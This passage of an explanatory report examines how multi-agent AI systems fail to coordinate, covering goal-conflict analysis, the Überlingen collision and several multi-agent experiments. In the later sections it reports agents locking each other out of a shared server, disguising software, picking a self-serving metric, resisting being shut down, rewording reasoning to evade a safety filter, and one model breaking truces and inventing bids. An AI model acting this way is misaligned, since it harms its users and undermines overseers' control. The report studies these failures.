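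*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* separates miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal, from conflict, where they fail because their goals differ. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently" from agents that "fail competently" in pursuit of their own goals. The difference affects what a company should do, because better messages can fix miscoordination but not a conflict like the one between the two managers who cut and hired staff. MAST doesn't show that such conflicts are rare in companies, because a team on a benchmark normally has one task and one principal, which leaves little to conflict over.

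Hayes makes a different mistake in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, which counts every failure in the study's first two categories as a specification problem. Those categories include repeated steps and lost conversation histories, which are hardly problems of specification. The 79% also comes from an earlier version of the study, and the two categories now make up 76.5% of failures. Hayes calls the records "production" failures, although they come from benchmark tasks.

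Better assignments could address some of these failures, but the data don't divide as neatly as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests. The paper matches the three categories of failure to the task and role specifications, the handoffs and the criteria for completion. A line on when to stop could address the 12.4% of failures where agents did not know when to stop, and a line on whom to ask could address another 6.8%. Better criteria for completion might prevent some of the failures in checking. But an agent that departs from a clear assignment will not necessarily follow a longer one.

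The shares also don't show which failures cause a team to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents running on newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition explains little. Wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. This suggests that the line defining "finished" in an assignment deserves more care than its category's share in MAST implies.

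Cemri and colleagues also tested clearer role descriptions in ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks. With the same model, the clearer descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

### Fixed areas or a shared goal

A planner can give each agent its own area, as in the drone assignment, or give all the agents the same goal and let them divide the work. Anthropic compared the two approaches in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the shared-goal approach, 45 agents received identical instructions, used a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the other approach, independent agents each searched a section of code that the researchers had picked.

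With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team with the shared goal found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The independent agents found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. The team therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. However, the researchers had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the team's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

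The advantage of the shared goal was that the agents could search wherever they expected to find more flaws, including places the planner had left out. It did not make them clearly better at searching the same code. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the team missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the team also had the forum and the reviews.

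This favours giving the drones fixed strips, because their map has to include every hectare and the planner already knows where each one is. Fixed assignments suit a search for flaws less well, because nobody knows beforehand where the flaws are, and the search is worthwhile even if it misses some.

### Does it help to assign roles or a boss?

The parts of a computer game have to work together, whereas finding one flaw rarely depends on finding another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and cooperate. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

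The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn. The choice of model affected cooperation much more. With 80 agents, teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the program, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both worked on the same files and got their changes accepted.

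This seems to contradict the ChatDev result, where clearer roles helped. One possible reason is that the game instructions settled who would do what, but a list of teams doesn't describe what makes a game enjoyable. Anthropic's explanation is that the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. A small benefit from the roles would also be hard to see when every result is bad. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that an organisation chart can replace a description of the result people want, but it doesn't show that roles are useless.

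### The case for using one agent

Something can get lost wherever an assignment divides work between agents, and using a single agent avoids that division. Anthropic's guide for developers describes companies that spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because they had to duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results.

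According to the guide, teams have a consistent advantage where irrelevant information would crowd one agent's context, where parts of the work can run in parallel, or where agents need different tools or instructions. It also recommends dividing work by the information each part requires, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons the code was written that way. In one experiment, separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

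The strongest figure in favor of teams also comes from Anthropic, whose multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in an internal test in 2025. But Anthropic also reports that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Part of the team's advantage may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. However, a single agent could not always use that many, because its context would fill up.

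A team may have all the facts it needs and still fail to use them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups on the other models in 17% to 36%.

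Other studies also found that agents give too much weight to the rest of the group's opinions. In research from Emory and Stanford, reported in Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), teams did worse than their best member even when they knew which member was the expert. The teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that many failures emerged only after agents had seen their peers' answers. Because the study selected failed runs, its figures can't show how often discussion helps.

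A physical team doesn't always need several agents either. The farm may need four drones to photograph 100 hectares before noon, but one program could plan all four flights and give each drone a route. Nobody would then have to write down which drone covers which lane or which one may take over a missing strip. But a drone that loses its connection can only follow its last route or return to base.

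## How can conflicts between goals be found before the agents act?

The better of the two drone assignments contains a conflict. It requires drone 2 to return to base at 10:40 and to stay at least ten metres from other drones. If all four drones have these two lines and are still working at 10:40, they will all fly to the landing area at once, and it is too small for them to stay ten metres apart. Each line is reasonable on its own, and on most mornings nobody would notice the conflict because the drones would finish at different times.

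Requirements engineers, who establish what a system has to do before anyone builds it, often face conflicting goals because they collect goals from many people. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) sets out a method for dealing with these conflicts. Some goals contradict each other outright. Others diverge, which means that they are compatible in general but impossible to meet together in some circumstance that can really occur, called a boundary condition.

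Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, give the formal definition. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the goals, Dom the known facts about the world, and B a circumstance. The goals diverge if some B satisfies

- {Dom, B, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false,
- {Dom, B, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for every i,
- B ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ).

The expression "⊨ false" means that the statements contradict each other. So when B holds, nobody can meet all the goals, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The requirement that the rest be achievable also ensures that B is possible and that every goal on the list is part of the conflict. The last line rules out the useless answer that the goals conflict whenever they aren't all met.

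### High water and methane

The standard example is a mine with a pump. One goal is to run the pump when the water is high, and the other is to stop it when there is methane in the mine. In temporal logic, they are

- always (high water → pump on at the next moment),
- always (methane → pump off at the next moment).

An ordinary consistency check looks for at least one course of events in which both goals hold. The goals pass because the mine might never flood or never contain methane. But if high water and methane ever occur at the same moment (the boundary condition), the pump has to be both on and off at the next moment. If the engineer drops either goal, the controller can meet the other.

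Some conflicts arise only among three or more goals, so comparing goals in pairs will miss them. Suppose a base has two chargers, and each of three drones must start charging within five minutes of landing. If all three land together and charging takes half an hour, any two can meet their goals but the third can't.

### Finding a boundary condition for the drones

An engineer can often find a boundary condition by working backwards from the goals. Suppose the field is a 1 km square with the base station at its south-west corner. Strip 4 runs along the eastern edge, so its far corner is about 1.41 km from the station. The radio normally reaches 1.5 km. Drone 4 has to photograph its whole strip by 10:40 and never leave radio range.

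1. To cover the strip, the drone must fly over the far corner at some moment before 10:40.
2. To stay in range, it needs a radio that reaches 1.41 km at that moment.
3. The goals therefore conflict if the radio's reach falls below 1.41 km before the drone has photographed the corner, and doesn't recover in time.
4. The engineer then asks whether this can happen. Interference from another transmitter could cause it, so the goals diverge.

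Whether these two lines in a drone's assignment conflict depends on when the reach drops and which strip the drone has. If the reach drops after the drone has photographed the corner, both goals can still be met. If it falls to 1.2 km before then, drones 1 and 2 can still finish, because their farthest corners are 1.03 and 1.12 km away, but drones 3 and 4 can't, because theirs are 1.25 and 1.41 km away.

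Programs can do part of this work if the goals are written in logic. The older technique handled only goals that fitted certain templates. Degiovanni and colleagues' program builds a graph of every way in which the goals can all hold, then describes whatever falls outside it. For the mine pump, it returns a condition broader than "high water and methane", one that also covers moments when there is methane and the pump is running, or when the water is high and the pump is off.

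Degiovanni and colleagues count this generality as an advantage, although they call the result a potential boundary condition that needs a further check. But the added cases are only moments when the controller has broken a goal. If the pump has to respond at once, as in their diagram of the example, the program's answer is equivalent to "the goals are not both met", which their definition of a boundary condition excludes. An engineer would still have to pick out the cases that can arise in the mine no matter how well the controller works.

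### Four remedies and their costs

Once the planner knows the boundary condition, the simplest remedy is to weaken a goal. Drone 4's assignment could say that if the radio's reach drops, the drone should photograph what it can and report the rest. With a reach of 1.2 km, it would leave out about 4.6 of its 25 hectares. The local goals would then no longer add up to the team goal, so someone has to arrange for the missing part to be covered and tell anyone whose contract assumes a complete strip. The planner should tie the exception to the boundary condition, because otherwise "photograph what you can" would also excuse poor work when the radio's reach is normal.

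Preventing the circumstance leaves both goals intact. If the base station stood in the middle of the field, no corner would be more than 0.71 km away, and the goals would conflict only if the radio lost over half its range. A mine can install better ventilation to keep methane out. However, prevention takes resources every day, including days when nothing would have happened. It also usually makes the circumstance rarer without ruling it out, so the team still needs a plan for when it occurs.

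The planner can also rank the goals. Under a strict ranking, an agent compares its options by the highest-ranked goal and considers the next one only to break a tie. If staying in range comes first, drone 4 will leave any number of hectares unphotographed to avoid one second without contact. That may be acceptable. Many flight paths stay within range, so the drone still chooses among them by coverage.

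A strict ranking does much more damage if the highest goal is to maximise a number. If a drone's highest goal is to keep its radio signal as strong as possible, the coverage goal almost never affects the choice of flight path, because two paths almost never give exactly the same signal. The drone therefore stays beside the base station. Similarly, a robot that must first minimise the risk of harming people has a reason never to move, because any movement adds some tiny risk. Designers can avoid this by setting a threshold, such as an acceptable level of risk, and letting the lower goals decide between all the options that meet it, though they then have to choose and defend that level.

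The last remedy is to give the decision to one agent or person, such as the drone operator. This suits conflicts whose best solution depends on details that nobody knows beforehand. But the decision-maker needs the relevant information and enough time, and the others must be able to reach them. The need for contact is a serious weakness for drone 4, because its conflict arises when the radio is failing.

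### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, issues instructions to the crew to climb or descend.

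The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet.

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb. The crew is starting to descend |
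| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports its descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller and TCAS had the same goal, and either alone could have prevented the collision. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation blog, quotes the BFU's finding that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would also have missed if both crews had followed only the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev's altitude at the time of the actual collision. However, the controller had acted too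 late to ensure the prescribed separation. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

The crews had no uniform rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. According to the BFU, the rules and instructions on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) writes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that US rules put TCAS first, while ICAO's did not mention such a disagreement. Staffing was also a cause, and the BFU criticised the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating for years that only one controller worked during quiet nights while another rested.

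The boundary condition was already known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, an incident Albright also recounts. An analyst could also have derived the condition from the design. It arises when the controller notices that two aircraft are on conflicting paths so late that TCAS has also begun to act, and the controller chooses the opposite direction.

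In November 2003, ICAO amended its rules to rank the two sources of instructions, giving TCAS precedence over the controller, according to MiGFlug. *Investigation Report May 2004*, a forum post that reproduces part of the BFU's analysis, explains that there may be no time to consult the controller and that TCAS works only if crews everywhere comply with it. A crew must therefore obey TCAS at once and then tell the controller.

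Not every crew obeyed the new rule. Near Bern in June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had followed TCAS at first but then followed the controller instead, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to an aviation forum.

### Looking for conflicting commands

The conflict at Überlingen was between commands, so comparing goals would not have found it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, examines the commands directly.

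1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the situations that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows each controller, the commands it can give and the information it gets back.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
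4. They work out how each dangerous case could arise and change the design or the rules to prevent it.

When several controllers can command the same thing, the analysts also have to examine combinations of their commands. Zurich and TCAS could each give the Tupolev an instruction to climb, an instruction to descend or no instruction. That makes nine combinations, two of them contradictory. The analysts would then ask how a contradiction could arise and go unnoticed. TCAS takes no account of what an air traffic controller tells the crew, and the controller depended on the crews to report what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS advisory 13 seconds before the collision.

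STPA doesn't require analysts to estimate how likely a combination is, so they have no reason to drop one because it seems improbable. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five controllers with three options each have 243 combinations. The method also works best when analysts can list the possible commands. A language-model agent can send another agent any text, so analysts have to restrict its messages or sort them into a few broad types, and a dangerous message may not fit any of those types.

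Another way to limit the work is to map where agents depend on each other. In the interdependence analysis that Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed for teams of people and robots, designers break the work into small tasks. For each task, they record who can do it, who could help, and what the partners need to know about each other. To find conflicts between goals, it also helps to list what the agents share. The drone assignment has nine lines, so four drones have 36 lines and 630 pairs of lines to compare, and designers can use the list to focus on a few of them.

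| What the drones share | Circumstance to examine |
|---|---|
| The landing area | All four return at 10:40 |
| The lane between strips 2 and 3 | Drone 2 photographs it while drone 3 turns at its edge |
| The radio channel | All four send their photographs at once |
| The operator | Two drones ask for a decision in the same two minutes |

The first row would have revealed the conflict in the assignment. A simple remedy is to give the drones different return times. But a map shows only the dependencies that its makers thought of, and physical dependencies are easier to think of than others, such as two agents' reliance on the same outdated document.

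### When the goals are compatible but the agents still collide

Agents can also fail even when their goals never conflict. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in two small grid worlds. The paper uses "emergence" to mean behaviour that satisfies every agent's local specification but violates the global one, which describes what the designer wants from the whole system.

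In both worlds, two agents had to reach targets in as few steps as possible. Each agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. Some agents planned their routes and others used reinforcement learning, but none considered the other agent when working out its behaviour.

In the first world, the agents had to collect coins. One agent was equally far from two coins, and if it chose the one nearer to its partner, the partner got there first. The same then happened at the next coin, so the agent followed its partner around and never collected anything. In the second world, the agents had to swap rooms through a single doorway. They were equally far from it, so they arrived together and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps.

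A formal search for a boundary condition might not have found the problem at the doorway, since the agents' goals are compatible. Both agents can reach their targets if one of them waits. They got stuck because neither had a reason to wait. A check for goal conflicts therefore also has to consider whether the agents will find a joint plan that achieves both goals.

Altmann and colleagues tested remedies that did not require the agents to plan together. For the planning agents, they gave steps different weights in different parts of the grid, which broke the ties between routes. For the learning agents in the coin task, they changed how each agent measured distance so that a coin counted as farther away if the other agent was in the way. At the doorway, they sent one learning agent on a short detour.

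Of 20 random arrangements of coins, 15 produced the chasing behaviour. The remedies reduced the steps needed to collect all the coins by at least four on average. At the doorway, the learning agents then took 13 steps on average and the planning agents took 16.8, but training there succeeded in only six of ten attempts. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds are very simple and that real designers may not know the global specification exactly.

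The researchers also designed these remedies after seeing the failures. The detour works because they knew where the doorway was and that the agents would arrive together. The experiment therefore supports running the agents together in a simulator and adjusting their specifications to correct unwanted behaviour. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the failures from the specifications alone.

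### What the risk reports recommend

Two reports by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, apply similar advice to language-model agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* covers teams under one organisation's control. It describes six ways such teams can fail. One is mixed motive dynamics, where agents pursue individually rational objectives and produce a poor result for the organisation, as the managers who cut and hired staff did. The report recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. It also recommends studying data from running systems, comparing the team with a suitable baseline and having testers try to make the team fail. Because each method has weaknesses, it advises organisations to look for agreement among several of them. The report deliberately doesn't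 propose treatments for the failures it identifies and analyses.

Reid and colleagues added treatments in August 2026. They distinguish measures that prevent a failure, measures that limit the damage and tests of whether those measures work. They offer a selection for organisations to choose from and don't prescribe any particular set. Several would help with conflicts between goals:

- Agents pass work on in a fixed format with required fields, so that missing information is visible.
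- Someone checks the final result against the user's original task as well as each agent's part.
- Testers run the whole team in the configuration in which it will be deployed, at first with few agents and few permitted actions.
- Testers deliberately introduce faults, such as contradictory results or an unavailable subagent, and see whether the team recovers.

The evidence for such measures is uneven. Reid and colleagues rate fixed formats among the most effective. Their example is a booking agent that assumes a contractor is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the agent ask for it. The example explains the measure well but doesn't test its effectiveness.

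They also suggest using different models in one team so that the agents don't all make the same mistakes, but their own evidence shows that this helps only to a limited extent. In a study they cite of more than 350 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, which led the rest to believe that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

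Altmann and colleagues' results support testing the whole team, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for language-model agents. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what tests cover and what happens in deployment. The number of possible situations multiplies with each agent, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the agents adapt to each other. Practical experience is also scarce. In mid-2026, the companies Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and companies seldom publish failures they discover internally.

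### What advance analysis misses

All these methods depend on someone's description of the team and its surroundings. If the planner's facts about the field leave out a neighbour who also flies a drone, no search of the goals will produce a boundary condition that involves the neighbour's drone. The methods also check only the goals as people wrote them. If a language-model agent interprets "stay in range" as advice, the planner has checked a different goal from the one the agent pursues.

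General-purpose agents make the description harder to complete. According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which doesn't exist for an agent that can attempt almost anything. Assessors therefore won't approve many agent systems, and these never get past the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until they can assess it, which also rules out some of the work they wanted it for.

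A planner can add a general instruction for conflicts that nobody foresaw, but that instruction needs checking too. The drone assignment requires each drone to ask the operator and to return to base if no answer comes within two minutes. If interference cuts off all four drones at once, they will all wait two minutes and then head for the same landing area.

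## What do agents do when their goals turn out to be incompatible?

If nobody finds a conflict in advance, the agents run into it while they work. Anthropic studied this in an experiment published in August 2026. The researchers assigned three copies of the same Claude model to migrate a shared Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend ran on a fourth. The researchers told none of the agents about the others. They ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

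These goals contradict each other because the backend can't end up in three languages. A planner who read the three assignments together would have noticed the conflict and could have ranked the goals before work began. The experiment tests what agents do when no planner has done this.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, revoked each other's server access and disguised their own software to keep the others from removing it. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended.

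| Ending | What happened | Which user got their language? |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | The user whose agent won |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | The user whose agent carried on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | It depended on the terms |
| Not settled | The agents were still in conflict after four hours | Nobody, or nobody for long |

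With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, the agents left apologies with the code, removed their harmful software, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had behaved badly and that its peers had behaved with integrity.

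### Why did the agents fight?

None of the agents had orders to harm anyone. A simplified example shows how such a conflict can grow out of ordinary work:

1. The Rust agent installs its version of the backend.
2. The Go agent replaces it with its own version, without realising that another agent is at work.
3. The Rust agent finds its work gone. It puts the Rust version back and adds a program that restores it whenever it disappears.
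4. The Go agent now loses its own work again and again, and concludes that somebody is sabotaging it.
5. It shuts down the Rust agent's program, which the Rust agent takes for an attack.

By the last step, each agent correctly believes the other is hostile, although neither was hostile at the start. The Rust agent could have prevented this at step 3 by asking who else might have a reason to change the backend. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, which came from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider the goals of others. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, outside security experts similarly say that neither agent understands the other's intent or authority.

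The agents also treated their instructions as absolute. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless cycle of replacements that would make the server unusable. Revoking access would seem like the lesser harm only if the agent had ruled out leaving its task unfinished. It could instead have stopped and asked its user whether the migration still mattered.

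Understanding each other would not have been enough, because no rule established which agent owned the backend. Each had a user's instruction and full technical control of the server, so each could believe that it was the one entitled to be there. Like the two managers who cut and hired staff, the agents could discover that their orders conflicted without learning who should give way. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a paper on power grids, lists the usual causes of conflict between agents, nearly all of which were present in the migration: misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, fragmented authority and bad timing.

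Adding a line to the assignment such as "if anyone else is changing the backend, stop and ask me" might have helped. Anthropic does not report testing such a line, and an agent could still disobey it, as Heng's teams broke their limit on commands.

### Are more capable models better at making peace?

The results seem to suggest so, since Mythos 5 reached the most truces and the oldest models did worst. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that cooperation does not simply follow from capability. The Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out before they resolved the conflict. In some episodes they then reversed the lockout and made peace, and Anthropic counted these as truces. Being better at carrying out actions also makes a model faster at carrying out forceful ones. Sonnet 5, which is not in the Mythos class, also reached truces more often than Mythos Preview did. (Its agents had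 also worked together best in the game-building experiment.)

A truce is less valuable if the agents reach it after a lockout instead of avoiding one, because restoring an agent's access doesn't undo what happened to the server in the meantime. On a real server, that could include an hour without service for customers. The 98% measures only how often Mythos 5 agents ended in agreement, so a company would also want to know how much damage they did first.

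The evidence supports the modest form of Anthropic's conclusion, that more capable models can't be assumed to cooperate. It doesn't show that capability and cooperation are unrelated, because the models also differed in generation and training, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. Anthropic suspects it matters whether a model consistently thinks about how others will react, and whether it stops and defers to a person when a situation is ambiguous. Deferring is hard to combine with what customers want from an autonomous agent, which is to finish long tasks without asking.

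### Who was entitled to make the bargain?

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. In Anthropic's example, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the code over to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

The Rust agent had looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning it called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It did not lie about the results, and performance is a reasonable thing to measure, but the agent chose that measure with the aim of winning.

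An online essay, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents' deal dropped two users' requirements. Only one language could be chosen, and even a decision by the users' own boss would have disappointed two of them, so the number of losers can't be the main objection. The essay's stronger point is that the users were entitled to decide what would count as an acceptable result, and the agents took over that decision.

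This can also make the result worse. The user who asked for Go may have wanted it because their staff know how to maintain Go programs, which a performance test doesn't measure. The agents replaced three goals that people had set with one of their own, which was to have the best-performing backend.

The contest had some merit because it stopped the damage, produced a result that all the agents could check, and left one working backend. If a server were failing at night and nobody could be reached, a temporary deal might be the best option, provided that the agents kept every version and told their users what they had done. But a change of programming language can usually wait until morning, when a person can find out why each user chose a language, notice that one of the instructions was a mistake, or cancel the migration.

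The agents have to ask the right person, however. If each asks only its own user, it may get the same instruction again, and the conflict continues with three people's approval. The question has to go to whoever is responsible for the backend. (Changing an agent's goal during work then needs rules of its own.)

*Agentic Workflows* proposes three ways to settle conflicts over shared resources: the agents negotiate with each other, a mediator leads them through a structured process, or a fixed procedure decides. The contest was a negotiation, which let the Rust agent influence the choice of measure. Under a fixed procedure, the server's owner could have ruled beforehand that the first agent to register a migration controls the backend until that agent releases it. Every agent would then know who has to give way, and none could tailor the rule to its own case, though the rule would not select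 for the best language.

If the mediator is a language model, it needs a rule too. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with several users needs an explicit way to decide between them when their objectives conflict, and that training with one user at a time does not provide one. Without it, the agent may favour whoever writes most assertively or the role that appears most often, so the choice of language for the backend could depend on which user sounded most certain.

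Agents that give way easily pose a different danger. Anderson says an important question is how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns them. Agents that never do so may fight over a server, but a group can more easily draw agents into a plan no user wanted if they give way whenever their peers agree. The losers in the contest accepted the result gracefully, which is welcome in a dispute over programming languages, but the same readiness to give way would be worrying if the group had agreed to hide something from its users.

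### Do agents keep their agreements?

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each player in a game of conquest races to achieve a secret objective. Players can make private deals with each other, but nothing enforces them. Language-model agents were significantly more reliable partners than people. They also bargained less hard, accepting 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people. The Go and TypeScript agents in the migration may have accepted a measure that favoured Rust partly because they were similarly agreeable.

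Agents do not keep truces in every setting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds while setting a record on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The business is scored on its profits, so breaking a truce can raise the score. The truces in the migration were only hours old when the episodes ended, and each was between copies of one model, so they provide little evidence about agreements that last for months or that somebody could profit from breaking.

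Another line of work tries to limit the harm when bargaining fails and one agent threatens another. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives an agent an additional goal, the surrogate, and requires it to react to threats against the surrogate exactly as it would to threats against its real goal. If the user hardly cares about the surrogate, an opponent can threaten it and get the same reaction, but the user loses little if the opponent follows through. The paper introduces four ways to implement this in language models and checks for side effects, for example with threats that affect neither goal. Surrogate goals would not have helped much in the migration, because those agents locked each other out to gain control of the server, not to force a concession.

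### How often would this happen outside a test?

The researchers deliberately created the conflict by assigning goals that could not all be met and giving every agent enough control of the server to lock out the rest. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, and treats the experiment as a stress test. The experiment can show how a conflict escalates and ends, but its percentages are not estimates of how often agents fight in real companies. All the agents were Claude models, so the results don't cover disputes between agents from different developers. Anthropic published the work as a blog post, without code or a formal paper.

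Anthropic writes that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment. In a separate document, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reports on monitoring its own use of the model and describes one accidental conflict. Several kinds of misconduct, such as getting around restrictions, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and agents shut down each other's programs even more rarely. In the one such case Anthropic had observed, Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they used different words.

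This is weak evidence of how often such fights happen, since it comes from one company's monitoring of one model. But it shows that agents can fight over a scarce shared resource even when their goals are compatible. The goals here were compatible because one agent's correct answer to a maths problem does not make another's wrong.

### Compatible goals, one queue

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Each agent's goal was to get its own jobs accepted, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

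Suppose two agents each request a place once per second, and each free place goes to a request picked at random. Each agent then gets half the places. If one of them switches to 30 requests per second, it gets 30 places out of every 31. But if the other does the same, each is back to half, and the system must handle 30 times as many requests. Asking more often raises an agent's share without creating more places, so the agents' local goals are not factored. Copies of one model are especially likely to increase their request rates at the same time.

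Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Each agent would still have an incentive to ignore the agreement, because doing so would get it most of the places. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends that the system itself limit each agent's requests and impose a waiting time between them. A limit enforced by software also worked for Heng's teams. With such a limit, an agent gains nothing by writing a faster program, and the agents don't need to trust each other.

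### Learning when to cooperate

In all these cases, the agents met others whose goals they did not know. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained agents to decide whether to work with such a partner or alone. Most earlier research on unfamiliar partners had assumed that all agents have the same goal, so that cooperating is always right.

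Let M be the agent's own goals, P the goals of its partners, and S the goals that one agent can achieve alone. The goals worth pursuing are

M ∩ (P ∪ S),

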